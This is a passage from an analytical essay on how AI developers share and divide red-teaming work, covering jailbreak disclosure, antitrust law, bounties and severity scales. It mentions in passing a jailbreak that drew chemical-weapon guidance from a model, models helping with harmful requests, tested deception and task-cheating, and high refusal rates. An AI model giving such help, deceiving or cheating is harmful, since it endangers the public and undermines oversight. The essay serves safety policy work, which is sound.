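That is just above 1/3, the level at which the two developers in the earlier example would split up between areas A and B. But if a model stays in use for twelve months and reports take three months to arrive, the rival loses a quarter of the benefit, and *s* falls to 0.252. Both developers would then search A, although society would be better off if one of them searched B.

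### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reported that they were good at obeying higher-priority instructions when instructions conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It judged o3 at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests.

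An exchange like this can reveal more than additional tests by the company itself, because the rival uses different methods. Different methods also helped in the AuditBench comparison. But the companies tested models that the public was already using. If they had exchanged models before release, they could have fixed any flaws before users encountered them.

More recent contacts are harder to assess. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, and compared this to cooperation among airlines (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, 2026). The story doesn't mention joint red-teaming, and the other two companies didn't immediately comment.

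### Competition and reputation

The Forum said in its May brief that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Most of the evidence that competition discourages sharing comes from how companies treat research papers, and they may treat red-team findings differently.

The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. It cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

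Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled pushback against research that drew attention to extreme risks, but Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company published most such work. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work on a problem without a solution. If companies applied that standard to red-teaming, they would withhold newly found flaws until someone knew how to fix them. At Anthropic, one researcher described a policy of publishing safety work even at a commercial cost, but another said teams also weigh its usefulness against the effort of writing it up.

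The essay's author is confident that companies keep some safety research to themselves but much less sure why. Lack of time may explain most of the withholding. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread by word of mouth, which could help companies whose staff live near each other.

The evidence of a commercial motive is more direct among makers of self-driving cars. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the essay cites, people in that industry described safety knowledge as a private asset that gave their companies an edge, and one called data "the new gold". An AI developer that advertises its model as the safest would have a similar reason to keep its safety findings private. It would resemble the drug companies in Akcigit and Liu's model, which gain when a rival wastes time on a dead end.

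Reputation can also affect how a company treats flaws that other people find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside red-teaming. This gives them a motive to play down reported jailbreaks, and they usually decide how serious each one is, often by criteria they don't publish. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, so both know the process well but have a stake in changing it.

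### Keeping attacks away from attackers

A company that published a working attack before anyone had fixed the flaw would help criminals. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more disclosure, warn against posting powerful jailbreaks on social media.

This is a strong reason to keep attacks from the public but a much weaker reason to keep them from a rival's security team. The Forum set up its confidential channel partly for material too sensitive to publish. Still, the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each company independently had a 2% chance of leaking a given attack, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11% with six companies and 33% with twenty. The Forum's plan to include more developers would therefore raise this risk, though a small company with a vulnerable model may need the information most.

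Developers may be able to reduce that cost by sharing less. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. If they are right, a rival could repair its model without receiving a full collection of attacks.

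### Legal risks of knowing about a flaw

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer that tells its rivals about a flaw creates such a record for itself and perhaps for them.

It is hard to tell how often this fear changes what companies do. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Fear of liability could explain why no one wrote back, but so could an understaffed safety team.

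The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if they must report whatever they share to a regulator. It therefore wants governments to keep mandatory incident reporting separate from voluntary exchanges, which also suit near misses and early warnings too minor to report. The Forum represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in keeping reporting requirements narrow.

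### Reports that reach only one developer

Outside researchers are well placed to find shared flaws, because they can try the same attack on several companies' models. Telling all the affected companies is harder. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any security-flaw reporting programmes they have.

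OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks through programmes that researchers must apply to join. Participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's covers all prompts, responses and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

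Suppose an attack works on four companies' models, and a researcher reports it to one of them under a non-disclosure agreement. That company repairs its model, but the other three stay vulnerable unless it passes the report on. It could share the report through the Forum, but only with other members. Non-disclosure agreements may also reduce the number of reports, since some researchers refuse to sign them and then have no safe way to disclose their findings.

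Anthropic has a more open programme for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme doesn't pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities.

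Under one proposal, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports of flaws, notify every affected developer at once, and give them a limited time to make repairs before the researcher may publish. Software companies have had something similar since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began accepting reports of vulnerabilities and arranging fixes across companies. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. However, developers don't have to respond, and they would need to agree on which reports are urgent. Some have begun working toward agreement with a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

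### Does antitrust law prevent sharing?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers. Telling a rival about a flaw is very different from agreeing with a rival to delay a new model, but people often call both "safety cooperation".

A Just Security article argues that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation even where the law would allow it. A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models may need to call a counterpart quickly, but company lawyers can't easily approve such calls in advance. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. A company can ask either agency for an opinion, but an answer often takes months. The article's authors helped develop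 a legislative proposal on the subject and advised on the bill that followed.

Their most specific evidence concerns *distillation*, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation by Chinese companies. Members had not discussed how to counter it.

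This shows that antitrust law can stop a useful conversation, but not that it stops developers from telling each other about jailbreaks. The Forum's members already share jailbreaks under rules that the Forum wrote to comply with antitrust law. Just Security also accepts that existing law presumably permits some exchange of information about AI security risks. Antitrust law probably makes developers share flaws more slowly and narrowly, but doesn't prevent them from sharing.

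Agreements to delay models are legally riskier. A court could treat one as a restriction on output, which can be illegal whatever its benefits. Even if the court weighed the effects on competition, the companies might not be able to justify the agreement on public safety grounds.

An agreement to divide red-teaming would fall somewhere in between. Each company would promise to leave some of the work to the other, but they wouldn't divide customers or withhold products.

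### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The same day, Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a House companion bill, H.R. 9914, which went to the Judiciary Committee.

The bill contains two exemptions from antitrust law. The first would let companies exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, on certain AI security risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce those risks. Only the second requires them to notify the Justice Department in advance. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), less precisely describes advance notice as a condition of "any coordinated action".

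Both exemptions cover only serious dangers, such as theft by a hostile country, help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could not use them to share examples of a chatbot insulting its users. This limit would focus the protection on catastrophic failures, where a developer is most likely to bear only a small part of the harm.

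A company that relied on an exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its action had another purpose. Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The first exemption excludes price-fixing, dividing markets, boycotts and exchanges of price information.

Neither exemption mentions dividing tests between companies. Joint testing with shared staff and results would seem to fit the first. But if one company promised not to test for biological risks because another was doing so, that might count as an agreement to limit testing, which would require notice under the second. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an arrangement that was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk. A division of work might increase that risk if one company neglected the area the others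 had left to it.

The bill had not become law by mid-September, and reports differed on its progress. Claims Journal cited an unnamed person who said Congress had added it to the annual defence bill, but Claims Journal also reported that the odds of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year were slim. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year.

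### Who wants an exemption?

In September, the debate shifted from sharing information to slowing development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, responded that companies seeking both new regulations and an exemption were asking for barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

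The Trump administration has also dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the request as a bid for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. But in April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, as Just Security notes.

The companies disagree about what they need. Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver. Google endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill. In the sponsors' announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a Google executive praised the bill for helping companies share information about threats and work together on standards and benchmarks.

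Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggest another way to organise safety talks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a group of antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed exempting agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law.

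Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Ferguson and the Chamber's experts were discussing much broader cooperation than the exchange of red-team findings, so their objections give developers little reason to expect trouble for telling a rival about a jailbreak. Official guidance confirming this could still help, because company lawyers could then approve such exchanges in advance. But guidance from federal agencies would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, which is one reason the bill's supporters want a law.

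### Repairs, clues and assignments

These arrangements affect the search in different ways. Some raise the spillover rate by helping rivals repair flaws, some pool private signals about where to look, and some could assign the work:

| Arrangement | Helps rivals repair flaws? | Pools signals? | Assigns work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Yes, among six companies | Partly, through warnings about threats and capabilities | Not in its published terms |
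| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Yes, for flaws found in each other's models | Partly, by revealing some of each company's tests | They exchanged models but chose their own tests |
| September 2026 contacts | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Paid programmes with non-disclosure agreements | Only if the company passes reports on | No | Not between companies |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Yes, if researchers tell other companies | No | No |
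| Banks–Schiff bill | Would reduce the legal risk | Would reduce the legal risk | Might permit it, but would not require it |

Warnings about capabilities could cause the crowding that Nakajima found when competing searchers pooled weak clues. If the Forum's members all learn that one company is worried about a particular capability, all six may test for it first, and the published terms of their agreement don't direct any of them to test for something else.

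## Which rewards or assignments would bring the search closer to the best allocation?

To encourage developers to spread out their searches, a government or an industry body could change what they gain from a find or suggest where each of them should look. Bavly and colleagues sketch how rewards might work in an innovation contest, where a sponsor adds a bonus to the finder's existing gain. In their main example, it would be a mistake to put the bonus in the obvious place.

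### A bonus on the right location

As in the earlier game with four locations, player 1 learns only whether the prize is in location 1, while player 2 learns whether it is in the first two or the last two. This time the locations are not equally likely:

| Location | Probability | Who searches it without a bonus | Who can search it with a 5% bonus on location 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | Both players | Player 1 |
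| 2 | 0.21 | Player 1 | Player 2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | Player 2 | Player 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | Nobody | Player 1 |
| Chance of finding the prize | | 0.85 | 1 |

When player 2 has to choose between locations 1 and 2, it duplicates player 1's search of location 1. Player 1 always searches location 1 when the prize is there, so player 2 would have to share it, but half of 0.44 is 0.22, which is still more than the 0.21 player 2 could expect from having location 2 to itself. Player 1 searches location 2 when the prize isn't in location 1, and player 2 searches location 3 when the prize is in location 3 or 4, so nobody searches location 4.

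A 5% bonus for a find in location 2 raises its value to 0.21 × 1.05 = 0.2205, just above 0.22. Player 2 now prefers to search location 2 alone, so player 1 can search location 4. The sponsor pays the bonus only if the prize is in location 2, so the expected cost is 0.21 × 0.05, or about 0.01.

A sponsor could not help by adding a bonus to location 4, even though it is the only location that neither player searches. Player 2 would still repeat player 1's search of location 1, leaving only two useful searches for the other three locations, and the players already use those on the two most likely ones. A bonus of 0.45 on location 4 would draw one player away from location 2 or 3 and lower the chance of finding the prize to 0.79 or 0.80.

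Even the right bonus doesn't guarantee the better result, because the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium with the bonus in place. As long as player 1 stays in location 2, player 2 would have to share that location too, and would expect only 0.11 there. The sponsor would also have to recommend the better plans and persuade each player that the other would follow them. Player 2 gains almost nothing from the change, so a somewhat larger bonus might be more persuasive.

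Bavly and colleagues also consider a flat bonus, which pays the same amount wherever the prize is found. It can help when an unlikely location attracts too much attention because its reward is large. Suppose one location has probability 0.1 and a reward of 5, and another has probability 0.2 and a reward of 1. Their expected values are 0.5 and 0.2, a ratio of 2.5, which is above the limit of two for players who split rewards equally. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the expected values to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the ratio to 1.5. A flat bonus would not fix the four-location example, because all finds there are worth the same and the bonus would raise every expected value in proportion.

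If the sponsor can vary the bonus by location and by player, it can always satisfy both conditions of the theorem. The cheapest way to do this is an open question. The sponsor would also need to know what kind of information each player has, such as the fact that player 2 in the example can't tell locations 1 and 2 apart. By analogy, a government that paid for tests in a neglected area of AI risk might only move red teams out of other useful areas, without ending the duplication that caused the neglect.

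A bonus could also work on developers that search only to repair their own models. In the earlier case, a shared flaw is in area A (probability 0.6) or area B (0.4), and a quarter of each finding's value reaches the rival. Both developers search A because, when one is there, the other expects 0.05 less from searching B than from searching A too. A bonus of just over 0.125 for a find in B would close that gap, at an average cost of about 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05.

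### Paying only a sole finder

Nakajima proposes a more drastic reward, in which a searcher gets the whole prize if it alone opens the right box, and nobody gets anything if two or more open it. He proves that every pure equilibrium is then first-best, provided that the searchers have the same beliefs, there are at least as many boxes as searchers, and every box might hold the target.

The rule works because each searcher's expected reward equals what it adds to the group's chance of success. A searcher alone at a box with probability *p* has an expected reward of *p*, and the group's chance would fall by *p* if that searcher left. A searcher that shares a box has an expected reward of zero, and the group's chance would stay the same if it left. So whenever a searcher gains by moving, the group's chance of success rises by the same amount.

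If two searchers share a box, some other box must be empty, and either of them would gain by moving there, so no pure equilibrium has a shared box. Searchers in separate boxes would still move to any empty box more likely than their own, so they stop only when they occupy the most likely boxes.

For example, three developers chose among four families of tests. One family had a 0.52 probability of revealing the flaw, and the other three had 0.16 each. When the developers split the reward equally, they all searched the likeliest family and found the flaw with probability 0.52. Under the sole-finder rule, two of them would move to separate families, and the probability of finding the flaw would rise to 0.84.

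This guarantee doesn't extend to searchers with different private information. In the four-location example above, player 2 would earn nothing by joining player 1 in location 1, but it would also earn nothing in location 2 while player 1 was there. It would have no reason to move, so the inefficient equilibrium would remain.

The guarantee also doesn't cover searchers who choose at random because they can't agree on who goes where. Suppose two developers each search one of three families, which contain the flaw with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the equilibrium where both use the same random rule, they find the flaw with probability 0.56 if they split the reward when both find it, and 0.61 if the reward goes only to a sole finder. The best allocation would find it with probability 0.80.

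The rule would work less well for safety work, because tests miss flaws and a second search is often worth having. Suppose two testers search an area that has a 0.6 probability of containing a flaw, and each has an independent 50% chance of detecting it if it is there. At least one of them finds it with probability 0.45, but in a third of those cases both do, and neither gets a reward.

Two testers who realised they had found the same flaw could agree that only one would report it and that they would split the prize. The sponsor would never learn that two people had found the flaw independently, which is evidence that an attacker could find it too. Researchers also need such overlaps to estimate how many flaws remain. A tester could also cancel a competitor's payment by copying its report.

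Testers would argue about what counts as the same flaw, since two prompts can exploit one weakness in different ways. Nakajima himself lists attribution, side payments, collusion and risk aversion among the obstacles. Developers would also still gain from repairing their own models, so the rule would influence paid testers more than the companies.

### Paying red-teamers for novelty

A gentler approach is to pay testers more for findings that differ from earlier ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tried this in two experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. Each participant had three conversations with a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tried to make it produce harassing replies.

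Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment, and scored its novelty by how far its meaning was from that of the most similar earlier reply. The control group saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus proportional to it. The treatment group saw both scores and earned a bonus that depended on their product.

The April experiment scaled novelty from 0 to 1, so the treatment group could never earn more than the control group for the same reply. The July experiment scaled it from 1 to 2, so the treatment group could never earn less. A reply that scored 0.8 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty on the April scale would earn 80% of the basic bonus in the control group, 24% in the April treatment group and 104% in the July one. The change also weakened the incentive to be novel, since raising novelty from 0.3 to 0.6 on the April scale would double a participant's bonus in April but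 increase it by only 23% in July.

Rehse and colleagues expected the treatment group to do better on their main measure of success, harassment multiplied by novelty, but it did worse in both experiments. With the hypothesis reversed, the p-values were 0.025 and 0.037, which is moderate evidence that paying for novelty backfired. The treatment group was significantly less successful at getting harassing replies, and its best replies were only slightly more novel, a difference that could be due to chance.

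In the April experiment, the treatment group produced more novel harassment per euro of bonus than the control group, and in July it produced less. The pay formulas partly explain both results, because the treatment group earned less than the control group for the same reply in April and more in July. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many messages they sent in either experiment, so the lower pay in April doesn't seem to have reduced the treatment group's effort.

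Novelty pay looks better if we ignore replies that were barely harassing. When Rehse and colleagues counted only replies above a minimum harassment score, the treatment group's replies were significantly more novel at every minimum they tried. The treatment group also did better on the combined measure at some of those minimums. A sponsor could therefore pay extra for novelty only when a finding is serious.

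Participants in the treatment group wrote more varied messages, but the model's replies were not consistently more varied. The average meaning of the group's messages also shifted. Rehse and colleagues suggest that people may have similar ideas about what is novel. If so, paying for novelty could move testers from one crowded area to another. A single score also doesn't show testers which areas nobody has tried.

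These participants were members of the public attacking a weak model, and Rehse and colleagues conclude that skilled testers are essential. Experts might find it easier to look for harm and novelty at once. The experiments also don't show how companies would respond, because companies can hire specialists and plan tests over months.

### Do bounties reward new flaws?

In August 2025, OpenAI ran a larger competition, with $500,000 in prizes for previously unreported vulnerabilities in two models with publicly available weights, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The topics included deception, cheating on assigned tasks and misuse of tools. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomed the challenge but found it unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about. Without a list of these, entrants could spend weeks on a flaw that the judges would reject as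 already known.

Software bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If two equally fast testers look for the same flaw, each has an even chance of getting the reward, so each has about as much reason to avoid the other as if they split the reward. But testers can avoid crowded areas only if they know where the others are looking.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's current programmes at length, don't mention any rules on duplicate reports. They want programmes to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to target a narrow kind of attack. A short programme on a single topic would send every participant to the same area at the same time.

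They also don't specify whether a flaw that a rival already knows about counts as new. If the second company pays in full, testers can earn a second reward by trying an old attack on another model, which takes much less work than finding a new one. If it pays nothing, testers have little reason to report the flaw, and the company's model may stay vulnerable. A smaller payment for attacks that carry over would encourage testers to report them while keeping the largest rewards for new discoveries. For now, non-disclosure agreements may prevent participants from reporting a shared flaw to a second company.

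To apply such a rule, a company would need a record of what its rivals know. The jailbreaks that Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged could serve as a partial record. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have a fuller one. It would grade every report by the same criteria, pay testers from a fund financed by the developers, and publish statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long repairs take. Because it would receive reports about every participating company's models, it could recognise duplicates and still notify every company whose model needed repair.

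### A common scale of severity

To pay more for serious flaws, a sponsor would need to agree with developers on which flaws are serious. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic proposed an industry-wide scale for grading jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic later published an early draft, developed with other companies, for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

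The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each should be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score four things:

- How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- How many different targets or tasks it works on.
- How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- How easily an attacker could discover or obtain it.

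The total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, it stays at CJS-0 whatever its other scores would be.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum followed in November with its own proposal, which grades jailbreaks by the capabilities an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

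Tying rewards to a scale like this could bring developers' priorities closer to society's. In the earlier invented example, a developer expected to gain 3 by searching for embarrassing failures and 1 by searching for catastrophic ones, while society would gain 3.6 and 100. The search for catastrophic failures succeeded only 1% of the time, so a find was worth 100 to the developer. A bonus of just over 200 per catastrophic find would reverse the developer's ranking, since 0.01 × (100 + 200) = 3, and would cost the sponsor only about 2 per search on average.

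But a developer can't decide where to search from severity alone, because the chance of finding each flaw also matters. Suppose one kind of flaw is two levels more severe than another but 30 times less likely to turn up. If each level is five times as serious as the one below, the severe flaw is 25 times as bad, and the developer should look for the milder one first. If the multiple is six, the severe flaw is 36 times as bad and should come first. Describing each level as "several times" as serious as the one below is therefore too vague to settle which flaw to look for first.

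Anthropic's draft also covers only cyberattacks, so it can't help a developer choose between testing for those and testing for biological weapons. None of its four scores depends on how many companies' models have the same flaw. By contrast, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scale from a bug bounty programme for AI, gives a jailbreak a higher score if it affects more models and more vendors.

Anthropic's method could even give shared flaws a lower score. Its draft gives the example of a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when no other tool could find the vulnerability, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Suppose one attack gets the same dangerous help from four companies' models. If graders count the other three models as tools that attackers already have, each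 company could rate its own flaw as minor, even though attackers would keep getting that help until all four companies fixed their models.

A flaw's score should rise when someone else finds it independently, since this suggests that attackers could find it too. A bounty that rejects duplicates could discourage people from reporting these rediscoveries. Companies could avoid this by recording every duplicate report, and perhaps paying a small amount for it, even if only the first finder gets the full reward.

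### Who could assign the work?

Bavly and colleagues say that if a game meets the theorem's two conditions, a sponsor doesn't need to offer a bonus and can simply recommend who should search where. It doesn't have to enforce the recommendations if they form an equilibrium. For example, an industry body might suggest that one developer start with automated tasks and another with conversations in less common languages. Each would still be free to test anything else.

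Assignment can help a great deal when searchers share weak evidence. In Nakajima's benchmark with sixteen boxes, eight searchers who pool their clues and then compete for a split prize find the target with probability 0.599. A coordinator with the same clues could reach 0.605 with only three searchers. Assignment saves even more searches when the searchers rely on a common source. If each copies the same clue 95% of the time, two searches assigned by a coordinator do as well as eight searchers following their own clues.

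Developers could also share testers. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues discussed forming a red-teaming community across AI organisations. They noted that rivals could gain by sharing what they learned but would worry about intellectual property and security.

Some outside testers, such as FAR.AI, already work across companies. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models.

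A shared tester can find an attack once and try it on every model. Suppose finding a new attack takes 100 hours and checking whether it works on another model takes two. Four separate teams would spend 400 hours finding the same attack, while one shared team would need 106 hours to find it on one model and check the other three. The shared team could use the time saved to search for other attacks.

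Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are well placed to do this because they can combine results that companies won't show each other. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside tests by the developers and by independent evaluators. One reason it gives is that governments have expertise and sensitive data that are especially valuable for such tests, which a search game would treat as private signals. However, if every developer had to pass the same government test, they might all search the same areas to prepare for it.

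### Coverage without a single method

Sharing testers or dividing the work permanently could leave each area with only one method of testing. This matters less if a team that misses a flaw would find it by trying again.

To take an extreme case, suppose four models share a flaw in one of four equally likely areas, and each of four teams can examine one area per round. Each team's methods have a 50% chance of being able to detect the flaw, independently of the other teams' methods. A team that misses it once will miss it every time. The chance that somebody has found the flaw is then:

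| | After one round | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team always examines the same area | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each team picks an area at random every round | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| The teams rotate through the areas | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

A permanent division of the work does better than no coordination in the first round but worse from the second round on. A single shared team that examined every area would also stay at 0.50 unless it changed its methods. Rotation covers all four areas in every round and brings a new method to each.

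Real teams do change their methods, so a permanent division would probably do better than this. But the danger remains, because in the AuditBench experiment an automated investigator using one method often found planted behaviours that it had missed with another. The case for rotation also assumes that developers share their findings. If they don't, a developer that leaves an area to its rivals may never hear about a flaw there.

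The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create could organise a rotation if its members reported which areas they had examined, how, and what they found, even if it was nothing. If it only published a list of minimum tests, the companies' results would be easier to compare, but every company would run the same tests and still choose alone where to look next.
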